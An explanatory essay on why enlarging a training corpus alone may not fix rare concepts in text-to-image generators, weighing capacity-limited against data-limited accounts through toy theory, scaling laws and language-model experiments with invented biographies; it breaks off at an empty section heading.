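# Why more training data alone does not fix rare concepts in image generators

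## What the argument says and the terms it needs

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E or Midjourney, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. These generators draw dogs, sports cars and beaches convincingly. They do much worse on things that rarely appear in the captioned web pictures they learn from, such as a regional costume, an obscure bird, or a dish that few people photograph outside one country.

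Banku, a dumpling from Ghana, is one such dish. In *CuRe*, a benchmark of how faithfully generators depict the world's cultures, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) show three attempts to generate it. The word "banku" alone produced a picture of a bank. "Banku" with "Ghana" produced a man. A dumpling appeared only when the prompt also said that banku is a dumpling, and it looked generic to Ghanaians. The systems they considered (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 dev and Ideogram 2.0) all date from 2024, and some later ones do better. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), annotators judged pictures of other objects, including a South Indian drum and a Kerala sari. They accepted the most pictures from GPT-Image-1, the newest of five generators, and none from FLUX.1 dev.

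There is an argument that enlarging the corpus, the whole collection of training examples, will not fix rare concepts in image generators, or at least not by itself. Scraping ten times as many captioned pictures from the web would yield about ten times as many pictures of banku, but the argument is based on how a model of limited size handles concepts that are rare in its training data.

### How a diffusion model learns

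Stable Diffusion and many of its relatives are diffusion models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe diffusion as "learning to remove noise step by step", and the training recipe, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in full, is not much more complicated than that. Take one picture $x_0$ and its caption. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption into a list of numbers $c$. The training program then picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the picture:

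$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, down to nearly 0, where only static remains. The main network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the encoded caption, and estimates the noise. The loss on that example is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. The program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that make it up, to reduce the loss a little, then moves on to the next pair. To draw a new picture, the trained network starts from pure static and repeatedly estimates and removes noise, with the prompt as an input at every step.

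Nothing in this recipe marks out which concepts matter, where a concept is anything a prompt can name and a picture can show. Training pushes down one number, the average loss over all $N$ examples in the corpus. Suppose for simplicity that each picture shows exactly one concept. Grouping the examples by concept turns the average into

$$L = \sum_k p_k\,\ell_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

where $\ell_k$ is the average loss on pictures of concept $k$. The number $n_k$ is the concept's count, the absolute number of training examples that show it. The fraction $p_k$ is its share. Nobody chose these weights; they fall out of taking an average. Real pictures show several concepts at once, and *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) deals with this by assigning regions of each picture to the concepts they depict, which leads to the same kind of sum, with each concept's loss weighted by its frequency among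 all concepts.

Even ordinary words have small shares. *LAION-Aesthetic* is a corpus of 600 million captioned pictures widely used to train open generators. In it, *Nightshade* (2023) found a mean share of 0.07% for ten concepts drawn from the words Midjourney users type most. The long tail consists of the very many concepts that each have a tiny share. The 31 million pictures used in *Imbalance in Balance* include 1.8 million of a man, 332 of a submarine and 24 of a greenfinch. Men outnumber greenfinches by 75,000 to one, and the greenfinch's share is below one in a million.

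The last term is capacity, which is how much information about the training data a model of a given size can store. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measure it in bits, as the information that the trained model carries about the distribution of its data. The number and precision of the parameters limit capacity. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. That is 16 bits per picture for a billion training pictures, or 1.6 bits per picture for ten billion. Real networks presumably store less. The model therefore cannot store all of its training data, so something has to determine which information it keeps.

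### Three things that go by the name "more data"

In proportional growth, the corpus gets larger and every concept keeps its share. For example, a concept with a share of one in ten million has a count of 100 in a corpus of one billion pictures. If the corpus grows proportionally to ten billion, the count rises to 1,000, but the share stays the same, so the concept's weight in the average loss also stays at one in ten million.

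If we instead add 9,900 new pictures of the concept to the original billion, the corpus grows by about a thousandth of one percent, but the concept's count rises to 10,000 and its share rises almost a hundredfold. Targeted addition means adding or repeating examples of chosen rare concepts so that their share rises. It is very different from a tenfold scrape and far smaller, though people describe both as giving the model more data.

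A developer can also run training over the same billion pictures ten times. The network then meets the concept 1,000 times, as it would in one pass over the ten-billion corpus, but it meets the same 100 pictures over and over. More passes change neither the share nor the number of distinct examples. (If the program repeats only the rare pictures, their share of what the network sees does rise, and that counts as targeted addition, though without any new pictures.)

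### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument against relying on a bigger corpus is short.

1. A model of fixed size has fixed capacity.
2. Training gives that capacity to whatever lowers the average loss most.
3. Learning a rare concept lowers the average loss very little, because the concept's share multiplies whatever the model gains on it.
4. Proportional growth changes no concept's share.
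5. So if a model learned a rare concept poorly from the smaller corpus, a model of the same size will learn it poorly from the larger one too.

A barely visible improvement in dog fur can lower the average loss more than learning everything about banku. Suppose the loss on every concept starts at 1. Halving the loss on a concept with a share of one in ten million lowers the average by 0.00000005. A concept with a share of 1% lowers the average by the same amount if its own loss falls by just five parts in a million.

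Gu and colleagues give the fullest statement of this reasoning, though for language models. They compare a fully trained model to someone filling a knapsack of limited size, who packs only the items worth the room they take. An item's value is how much one more unit of capacity would reduce the loss. The model doesn't learn facts whose share is too small, however long training lasts. The threshold share is the share below which a fully trained model of a given size fails to learn a fact or concept. In their account, it falls as the model grows.

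Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating this argument for image generators, in *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-Imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation*. They hold that common classes "monopolize an unnecessarily large portion of the model's capacity", and their claim about corpus size goes further than the five steps above. In their two-class theorem, the common class sets the direction of the updates in a larger fraction of the network's parameter matrices as the total number of examples rises, even if the ratio between the classes stays fixed. This happens because random variation between examples averages out, so the common class affects the updates more consistently. On this view, adding data in the same proportions would make matters worse for rare concepts, but a simplified model with two classes is limited support for that conclusion. The theorem also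 concerns which class dominates the updates, which does not directly show what the finished network can draw.

An earlier, related argument appears in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023). They were puzzled that Stable Diffusion failed on many concepts with several thousand training pictures, which should have been plenty. One possible explanation was interference, in which training updates for common concepts undo what the network had learned about rare ones. Samuel and colleagues argued instead that the network has learned the rare concept but can draw it only from some of the random noise it might start with. If they are right, a bad picture is weaker evidence of bad learning than it seems.

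Proportional growth leaves every concept's share of the data unchanged by definition, but real corpora rarely grow that way. LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs consist of the 2.3 billion English-captioned pairs of LAION2B-en plus pictures with captions in other languages. Adding those pictures surely shifts the share of many regional concepts. The argument also assumes that training produces the best possible model of a given size, and actual training may stop well short of that.

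The argument depends more on an assumption that the numbered steps omit, which is that capacity is scarce. If a network has capacity left after learning the common concepts, it can still learn the rare ones despite their small share. In the simple synthetic scenes of *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), diffusion models got attributes and spatial relations right more than 90% of the time even when the training mix was highly skewed. This shows that a skewed mix alone is not enough to keep a model from learning rare concepts, but it hardly refutes the argument, because a web-scale corpus is much harder to fit into a network.

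How much extra a network has to learn for a concept matters, as well as the concept's share of the training data. A rare dish that looks much like a common one may require almost no extra learning, but the network may draw it less accurately. In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) found that in diffusion models with unbalanced training data, the internal representations of rare classes overlap with those of common classes, so the rare classes take on features of the common ones. The generic dumpling that appeared in place of banku looks like an example of this, although one picture cannot settle it. The bank probably came from the spelling of "banku".

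### The rival explanation

A skeptic can reject the argument's final step, which infers that the result is the same because the weight is the same. A hundred photographs of banku, perhaps half of them from one restaurant, may not contain enough information to show what banku looks like in general, but a thousand might. The weight determines how much a network can reduce its loss by learning the concept, not whether the photographs contain enough information to learn it.

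The rival account holds that rare concepts are data-limited, meaning that the model has seen too few examples of them, or examples that are too similar, and that more data does help. In the argument above, they are capacity-limited because the model uses its capacity for other concepts, so more data in the same mix does not help. Rege and colleagues take the data-limited view in passing when they attribute errors in the tail to a model that "has not seen enough examples". The main study behind that view is *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), which relates performance on a concept to its frequency in the training data. It finds that the need for data grows exponentially, so each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the number of examples again.

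*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Stable Diffusion models begin to imitate a face or an art style recognizably once the training corpus holds between 200 and 600 pictures of it. A concept that appears in one of every ten million pictures would have about 230 pictures in LAION2B-en and about 585 in a corpus the size of LAION-5B. If a fixed count is what matters, and if the estimate applies to dumplings as well as faces, proportional growth could take such a concept from near the bottom of that range to near the top, even if its share stayed the same.

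The two explanations part company over what should happen when somebody changes one thing and holds the rest still.

| Change | If the concept is capacity-limited | If the concept is data-limited |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus grows proportionally, same model | No improvement | Improvement, since the count rises |
| Model grows, same corpus | Improvement | Little or none |
| Rare share rises with no new rare pictures | Improvement | Little or none |
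| New rare pictures replace repeats, same share | Little or none | Improvement |
| New rare pictures raise both share and count | Improvement | Improvement |

Adding pictures of a rare concept raises both its count and its share of the training data, so an improvement would not show which one mattered. *Imbalance in Balance* separates the two using pairs of concepts that never occur together in its corpus, such as a piano and a submarine. One comparison makes the training set five times as large while keeping the ratio between the concepts constant. Another removes piano pictures until the two concepts are equally common, which raises the submarine's share without changing the number of submarine pictures. The paper tests whether the model can draw both concepts in one picture, which is harder than drawing a submarine alone.

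Making the model larger is a less clean test than the table suggests, because larger models also tend to learn more from the same number of examples. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by considering what a small model could do with unlimited data. They call the gap between it and a given larger model learnable via data scaling if the small model would eventually catch up, and say that closing the gap requires model scaling if it would not. They define both terms for a model's total loss, and their large-scale experiments use language models, but the distinction is the same as the one between data-limited and capacity-limited.

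Under this distinction, whether a concept is data-limited or capacity-limited also depends on the model and its training data. Banku might be data-limited for a large network that has seen 100 pictures of it, and capacity-limited for a small network that has seen 100,000. If the model stays the same while the corpus grows, banku can change from data-limited to capacity-limited. The first tenfold increase in data might then improve the model's images of banku a good deal, and the second might not improve them at all.

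## Theory: which concepts a model of limited size stores

The claim that training gives capacity to whatever lowers the average loss most can be stated as an exact optimisation problem, and several researchers have solved simplified versions of it. Their solutions all rank what a model could learn by how much it lowers the loss. They differ on whether the model leaves out the lowest-ranked concepts entirely or stores blurred versions of them.

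### The marginal-value rule

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers. The length of that list, called the layer's width, limits how much information can pass through. Researchers describe this information as a set of features, which for a picture of a dish might include a round shape, a glossy surface or a leaf wrapping.

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) worked out how a network should divide a layer of width $W$ among more than $W$ features. Each feature has a vector, the direction in which it pushes the layer's numbers. If that vector is perpendicular to all the others, the feature has a whole dimension to itself and its capacity $C_i$ is 1. If two features have vectors of equal length along the same line, each has half a dimension. A feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0, and all the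 capacities add up to at most $W$.

The best division of this budget is the one with the lowest loss $L$. It comes with a single cut-off value $\lambda$:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\le \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 0 \text{ (ignored)}\\ = \lambda & \text{if } 0<C_i<1 \text{ (partly stored)}\\ \ge \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 1 \text{ (fully stored)}\end{cases}$$

The left-hand side is the feature's marginal value, meaning how much the loss falls per unit of extra capacity. If two partly stored features had different marginal values, moving a little capacity from the less valuable one to the more valuable one would lower the loss, so the division could not have been the best. The network ignores a feature if its marginal value is below $\lambda$ even when it has no capacity. Rare concepts are at a disadvantage because a concept's share multiplies the marginal value of its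 features, just as it multiplies the concept's loss in the average.

This derivation assumes only that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and that for each possible division of the budget, some setting of the network's parameters achieves it. It doesn't depend on how capacity is measured, so the rule also holds for a budget in bits.

Near the cut-off, the network can store many features partly if capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each addition to a feature's share helps less than the one before. If each addition helps more, the network stores a feature fully or not at all. Scherlis and colleagues solved one small model exactly and found that rarely active features have diminishing returns, because two of them seldom appear together and so seldom interfere. That is encouraging for rare concepts, but all the features in the small model are equally rare, so the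 result does not settle what happens to one rare feature among many common ones.

### Share times strength

Huang and colleagues give an exact answer for concepts with unequal shares in a simpler, linear network. Their training data mix several tasks, which stand in for concepts. Task $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data and requires the network to reproduce certain features of a random input. The strength $s_{k,j}$ of the $j$-th feature of task $k$ is the squared error on that task if the network leaves the feature out. An encoder reduces the input to $W$ numbers that all tasks share, and each task has its own decoder. No feature belongs to two tasks.

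If the encoder keeps the $m_k$ strongest features of each task, the average loss is

$$L = \sum_k p_k \sum_{j>m_k} s_{k,j}$$

Keeping a feature therefore lowers the average loss by $p_k\,s_{k,j}$, its share times its strength. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. It follows that the best network of width $W$ keeps the $W$ features with the highest utility (their Theorem 3).

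In a linear network, combining several features into one number does not lower the loss. The proof collects all the features in one matrix $G$, each weighted by its utility, and writes the loss as $\mathrm{Tr}(G) - \mathrm{Tr}(U^\top G\,U)$. The columns of $U$ are the $W$ directions that the encoder keeps, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ky Fan's maximum principle, a standard result, implies that the loss is smallest when the encoder keeps the $W$ leading eigenvectors of $G$. If no two tasks share a feature, those eigenvectors are the individual features.

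The theorem effectively assumes unlimited data, because its loss is an average over the whole distribution that the training examples come from. A finite corpus gives only a rough estimate of the features, especially for a concept with a hundred pictures. Enlarging the corpus can therefore bring a network closer to the best allocation for its width, but not beyond it.

### An example with three concepts

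Suppose that a common, a moderately common and a rare concept have shares of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and that the $j$-th feature of each has strength $1/j^2$. The strongest feature of the rare concept then has a utility of 0.01. Nine features of the common concept have a higher utility, the weakest at $0.89/81 \approx 0.0110$, and so do three features of the moderately common concept, the weakest at $0.10/9 \approx 0.0111$. The rare concept's strongest feature therefore ranks 13th, so a network of width 12 stores nothing about the rare concept.

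The table shows how many features a network keeps in each case. The percentages are the share of each concept's total strength that the network leaves out.

| Width | Shares | Common | Middling | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 9 (6% missing) | 3 (17%) | 0 (100%) |
| 12, ten times the corpus | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 9 (6%) | 3 (17%) | 0 (100%) |
| 12 | 0.88, 0.10, 0.02 | 8 (7%) | 3 (17%) | 1 (39%) |
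| 26 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 18 (3%) | 6 (9%) | 2 (24%) |

Doubling the rare concept's share moves its best feature from 13th place to 9th. The network then stores 61% of the rare concept, and the common concept loses less than one percentage point. Targeted addition looks attractive in theory because, near the cut-off, a small change in share makes a large difference to the rare concept and hardly any to the common one. Widening the network to 26 also works, but less efficiently, because nine of the 14 added places go to the common concept.

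People sometimes describe a model as dividing its capacity in proportion to frequency. That is not what happens here. The common concept has 8.9 times the share of the middling one but only three times as many features. A network keeps feature $j$ of concept $k$ if $p_k/j^2$ is above the cut-off $\lambda$, so the number of features it keeps is

$$m_k = \left\lfloor \sqrt{p_k/\lambda}\, \right\rfloor$$

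where the brackets mean rounding down. Allocation thus follows the square root of share, and the rounding is what leaves the rare concept with nothing.

The square root comes from the choice of $1/j^2$. With strengths of $1/j^q$, the number of features grows as $p_k^{1/q}$, which is proportional to share only when $q=1$. The choice of $q$ matters a good deal for rare concepts. If strengths fall off slowly, as $1/j$, the common concept has many features worth storing, and the rare concept's best feature drops to about 100th place. If strengths fall off quickly, as $1/j^4$, that feature rises to fifth.

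In the corpus with 75,000 pictures of a man for each greenfinch, 273 features of a man would rank ahead of the first feature of a greenfinch under the $1/j^2$ rule. But the greenfinch's first feature might be stronger than the man's, and if it is strong enough, it can make up for the greenfinch's small share of the corpus. A model can therefore store more features of one concept than of another that is equally rare.

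Capacity is scarce in this example because the common concept has an endless list of features to store. If it had only five, the rare concept's best feature would rank ninth, and the network of width 12 would keep it. In the simple synthetic scenes mentioned earlier, the common concepts may similarly have few enough features to leave room for the rare ones.

### Capacity in bits

Width is a convenient measure of capacity for a toy network, but a real generator has many layers of different widths. Measuring capacity in bits lets us compare networks of different designs. In measurements, language models store far less than the maximum of 16 bits per parameter.

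Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could not guess the answers and had to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li used the accuracy of each model's answers to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored, and found about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and designs. Reducing the trained parameters to 8-bit precision did not lower this figure, but reducing them to 4-bit precision lowered it to 0.7. Each invented person takes about 48 bits, so a billion parameters storing 2 bits each would hold roughly 40 million people.

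Later estimates vary with the method. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised their average only from 3.51 to 3.83. They counted any information about the training strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could produce when asked, so the higher figure does not contradict the lower one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for its own small transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

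If image generators stored 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a billion parameters would hold only 2 to 4 bits for each of a billion training pictures. They may still have room for the concepts, because thousands of pictures of dogs can share one description of what dogs look like. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a concept such as banku. If each concept took 10,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration, a billion parameters could hold descriptions of 200,000 to 400,000 concepts, provided they stored nothing else.

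### The threshold share

Gu and colleagues turn the knapsack comparison into a formula by expressing the model's capacity limit in bits. They treat a fully trained model as the best possible learner among those that store at most $M$ bits of information about the data.

If a corpus contains only random facts, all equally common, then storing any bit of any fact lowers the loss by the same amount. The loss therefore falls linearly as $M$ grows, until the model has stored everything. There is no threshold share in this case, and a larger model stores more of the facts.

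A threshold appears when the facts make up a small part of a much more complicated corpus, such as text from the web. The best achievable loss on the rest of the corpus falls ever more slowly as capacity grows. Gu and colleagues assume that it follows a power law,

$$F(M) = F_\infty + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}}$$

where $F_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Such curves fit language models well. One more bit spent on the rest of the corpus lowers the loss by the slope of this curve, $\alpha A/M^{\alpha+1}$. One more bit spent on a fact with share $f$ removes one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by $f$. The fact is worth storing only if $f$ is larger than the slope, which gives the threshold share:

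$$f_{\text{thres}} \approx \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Every bit of a fact has the same value, so as a model grows, a group of equally common facts goes from not worth storing at all to worth storing in full. Once the model reaches the size where this happens, it needs only as many more bits as the facts contain to store the whole group.

Gu and colleagues fitted an $\alpha$ of about 0.28 for one web corpus, and the exponent in their experiments was fairly close to the one the formula predicts. With that value, a model ten times as large has a threshold share about 19 times lower, and a fact that is ten times as rare needs a model about six times as large. The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so by this account, adding data in the same proportions cannot lift a fact over the threshold.

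The example with three concepts obeys the same formula, with width in place of bits. When strengths fall as $1/j^2$, the total strength that the network leaves out shrinks roughly as $1/W$, so $\alpha$ is 1, and the cut-off utility shrinks as $1/W^2$. In general, when strengths fall as $1/j^q$, $\alpha$ equals $q-1$. If the features of web text followed this pattern, an $\alpha$ of 0.28 would mean a $q$ of 1.28, and allocation would be proportional to share raised to the power 0.78. This is closer to proportional allocation than the square root is, and worse for rare concepts. The inference is rough because real features may not follow such a regular pattern, and image generators may not have the same $\alpha$ as text models.

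For images, a concept's threshold share also depends on how good the picture has to be. A drawing of a dish can have the right shape and the wrong texture, whereas an invented person's employer is either right or wrong. In the example, the second feature of a concept is a quarter as strong as the first, so it needs four times the share to be worth storing.

### What unlimited data leaves behind

Huang and colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on a toy network. Researchers who train models of many sizes on corpora of many sizes find that the loss roughly follows

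$$L(M,N) = L_0 + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{N^{\beta}}$$

where $M$ is now the number of parameters, $N$ is the number of training examples and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that researchers fit to the results. As $N$ grows without limit, the last term goes to zero and the middle term stays where it is. A model of fixed size therefore stops improving at $L_0 + A/M^{\alpha}$.

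Suppose a small model has a middle term of 0.20 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A model ten times as large then has a middle term of about 0.10. If the larger model is trained on enough data to bring its last term below 0.10, its loss is lower than the small model could reach with any amount of data.

This is good evidence that size sets a limit, but it leaves two gaps. Nobody has trained a model on unlimited data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold at that extreme. The formula also describes only the total loss, so we can't use it to identify which concepts the small model is missing. Theorem 3 suggests that the model lacks the features with the lowest utility, which include most of what there is to know about rare concepts and also the finer details of common ones.

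The same formula also supports the other side. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to $M \times N$, and for a fixed amount of it, loss is lowest when $\alpha A/M^{\alpha} = \beta B/N^{\beta}$. If the two exponents are similar, the data and size terms are then about equal, so about half of the avoidable loss in a model trained this way comes from too little data. With a $\beta$ of 0.3, ten times as much data would halve that part. Proportional growth should therefore noticeably lower the average loss of many real models, though the formula does not show how much of the improvement reaches rare concepts.

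### Training that stops early

Both the threshold formula and Theorem 3 describe a model that has finished learning. Reaching Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the model stored about 1 bit per parameter.

If a dataset grows tenfold in the same proportions, so that a model sees each fact 1,000 times instead of 100, a model of the same size stores twice as much. Beyond 1,000 exposures, more may add little. The facts in this experiment were all equally common, so it did not test competition between common and rare ones. But Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures per useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as many useful facts as it did with 100 exposures and no junk. With 1,000 exposures and the same share of junk, it stored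 about 77% as many as in that junk-free case. Much of what looks like limited capacity may therefore be the result of too little training.

Developers probably stop training image generators well short of full training. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), diffusion models trained on pictures of faces eventually began to reproduce individual training pictures. This began later when the training set was larger, even when the models had been trained on each picture equally often, and sooner when the network was larger. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that with most practical training sets, models would start reproducing individual pictures only after more training than any reasonable budget allows.

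This evidence is indirect, because copying a particular photograph is different from learning what a dish looks like. Still, if training ends long before a network has stored all it could, a rare concept may be missing because training stopped before the network learned it, rather than because the network lacked capacity. The result would look much like a threshold share, since common concepts come first in both cases. But training longer on a larger corpus would then lower the cut-off, which the threshold formula rules out for a model of fixed size.

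### Storing everything, but less clearly

The hard cut-off in Theorem 3 depends on the network being linear. Real networks are nonlinear and can use superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' vectors overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this suits rare features because two of them seldom appear in the same input, so their overlap seldom causes an error. A frequent feature may need a direction that overlaps less with those of other features.

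*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a small network trained to compress a long list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When superposition is weak, the network stores the most frequent features without overlap and drops the rest, much as in Theorem 3. When it is strong, the network stores all the features with overlap, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of frequency distributions.

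Liu and colleagues could get the same network, trained on the same data, into either regime by changing weight decay, a setting that normally shrinks a network's parameters a little at every training step. At equal width, the networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss. Limited size therefore does not make a hard cut-off inevitable, and a network that has one may be using its capacity less well.

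Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models and found strong superposition in all of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites further experiments on language models that support the inverse relation with width. These findings are the most serious challenge to the idea that a model learns nothing about a concept below some threshold share. But Liu and colleagues' account of language models is mainly about tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. There are about fifty thousand tokens, and most appear far more often than the name of an obscure dish. A model could store every token in overlapping form and still leave out many facts, as Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest.

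Even if a model uses superposition to store more concepts than it has dimensions, more data in the same mix will not fix rare concepts. When many vectors share $W$ dimensions, some pair must have a squared overlap of at least about $1/W$. Liu and colleagues drew fresh examples at every step and trained until the loss stopped falling, and the overlap remained. Frequent features also tended to get longer vectors, which makes them easier to recover. A rare concept in such a network would leave some trace, but other concepts would keep interfering with it, and only a wider network would reduce the interference.

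### When a rare dish resembles a common one

The tasks in Theorem 3 have no features in common, and Gu and colleagues likewise assume that the facts and the rest of the corpus carry separate information. Assuming no overlap is reasonable for the birthdays of invented people but wrong for food, since banku shares its rounded shape and doughy surface with many other dumplings.

The matrix $G$ in the proof of Theorem 3 also covers features shared by two concepts, by adding up each feature's utility to both. Suppose that the rare concept's strongest feature is the same as the common concept's third. Its utility is then $0.0989 + 0.01 = 0.1089$, which ranks it third overall instead of 13th. The network of width 12 therefore stores it, almost entirely because of its utility to the common concept, and the rare concept gets 61% of its total strength without needing a separate feature stored for it.

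The features that set the rare concept apart get no such help. The rare concept's second feature has a utility of 0.0025 and ranks 25th, so every network with a width between 3 and 24 would produce a generic version of the concept, with only the features it shares with the common one.

Close resemblance to a common concept can even make a rare concept's distinguishing features harder to learn. If the rare concept's strongest feature lies at an angle of 30 degrees to a common one, a network that stores the common feature already captures about three quarters of the rare one (the squared cosine of 30 degrees). The remaining quarter, which distinguishes the two, has a utility of only about 0.0025 instead of 0.01.

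Banku's resemblance to other concepts reduces the number of bits needed to describe it, but does not lower the threshold share for the remaining bits. Those bits are useful only when banku comes up, so each is still worth no more than banku's share.

Theorem 3 also gives every task a separate decoder that takes up none of the network's width, so it doesn't count the capacity needed to store which features go with which task. In an image generator, some part of the system has to store the link between the word "banku" and the features of a dumpling, and that link is useful only when the word appears. A generator could be able to draw a dumpling well and still not connect it with the name. This fits the three attempts to generate banku, in which a dumpling appeared only when the prompt used the word "dumpling". Training on more pictures of unnamed dumplings would not teach the generator this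 link.

### What the average loss measures

All of these results assume that training minimises the average loss, but a developer can weight some pictures more than others. In the three-concept example, counting every picture of the rare concept twice in the loss has the same effect as doubling its share, and the network of width 12 keeps eight, three and one features. The allocation therefore depends on how the developer weights the data as well as on the size of the model.

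Features that affect a large area of a picture also tend to count for more in a diffusion model's loss than features that affect a small area, because the loss adds up errors over the whole picture. Learning the colour of a regional costume may lower the loss a great deal, while learning the pattern on its border, which shows where the costume comes from, may lower it very little. A model could store most of the features that lower the loss and still draw a costume that no one from the region would recognise. Adding more pictures in the same mix would not increase the border's effect on the loss.

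## Controlled experiments with language models

The cleanest tests of the threshold share come from language models, because an experimenter can invent a fact, add it to the training text at an exact share, and check whether the model recalls it. This is harder with pictures, because nobody knows exactly how many of a billion web pictures show a particular dish.

### Invented biographies in web text

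Gu and colleagues used the same kind of invented biographies as Allen-Zhu and Li, with five random facts about each person. They mixed the biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models with the Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each time a biography appeared, its five sentences were in a new order, and each sentence used one of five wordings. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

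Each run in the main series trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. Only the proportion of biographies in the training data changed between runs.

| Biographies as part of all text | Share of one biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 3.2 million | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.8% |
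| 30% | 1 in 1.1 million | 7.3% |
| 35% | 1 in 910,000 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 1 in 800,000 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 1 in 710,000 | 58.1% |

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.44%, so the model learned essentially nothing from the biographies when they made up a fifth of its training data. Raising the mix from 25% to 45% less than doubles each biography's share of the data, but accuracy rises from 0.8% to 58%. Similarly, a model with 410 million parameters, trained on a mix containing 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy up to a 30% mix and about 80% accuracy at a 40% mix.

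The small model had room to store every biography several times over. All 320,000 people take about 15 million bits, and at Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million bits. The model evidently used its capacity for web text instead. The knapsack account predicts this result, which is hard to explain if a model simply learns whatever fits.

The jump also appears in the loss on the biographies, which can change smoothly, so it is not an artifact of exact-match scoring. Repeating the runs with three random seeds changed the accuracies by only about three percentage points. Gu and colleagues also varied the batch size, the amount of text the model reads before each parameter update. Doubling the batch size doubles how often a biography appears per update but leaves its share of the text unchanged, and accuracy varied with the share.

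The same pattern appeared when the mix was fixed and the size of the model varied. Accuracy stayed near zero up to some model size and then climbed above 60%. When biographies made up less of the text, this jump occurred at a larger model size. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, because those runs used only one or two billion tokens and at most 20,000 biographies. They show that large models have a similar jump early in training, but not that it persists.

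### Training for longer

To test whether the small model just needed more training, Gu and colleagues extended the 20% run from 32 billion tokens to 512 billion. Accuracy was still near zero, even though the model had by then been trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

This is also the closest the language experiments come to directly testing proportional growth. FineWeb-Edu has over a trillion tokens, so the extra web text was new. Each biography has five sentences, which can appear in any order and each be worded in five ways. That allows 375,000 versions, so nearly all of the extra biography text was also new, although it repeated the same facts. In effect, the corpus grew sixteenfold in the same proportions, and the model learned no more about the people in it.

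In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk text, 1,000 exposures recovered most of the loss, which suggests the opposite. The two experiments differ in their models, fact sets and filler, so it is difficult to say which difference matters. The theory suggests it is the filler, since the threshold formula depends on there always being more to learn from the rest of the corpus.

With enough training, a model might learn some facts that fall below the threshold, but each small drop in their share of the text greatly increases the training needed. When biographies made up at least 40% of the text, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion as their share fell. Below 40%, it grew much faster. Gu and colleagues fitted a power law to the runs with at least 30% biographies and used it to predict how long a model trained on a 25% mix would take to reach 40% accuracy. It took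 more than 2.9 times as long as predicted.

*Hubble* (2025) makes the reverse comparison, keeping the count the same while the share falls. To study memorisation, it trained language models with one and eight billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without a set of inserted passages. The models memorised the same passages less well when the corpus was larger, an effect *Hubble* calls dilution. The number of examples alone is therefore not enough to predict what a model will retain, at least for verbatim text.

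### How fast the threshold falls

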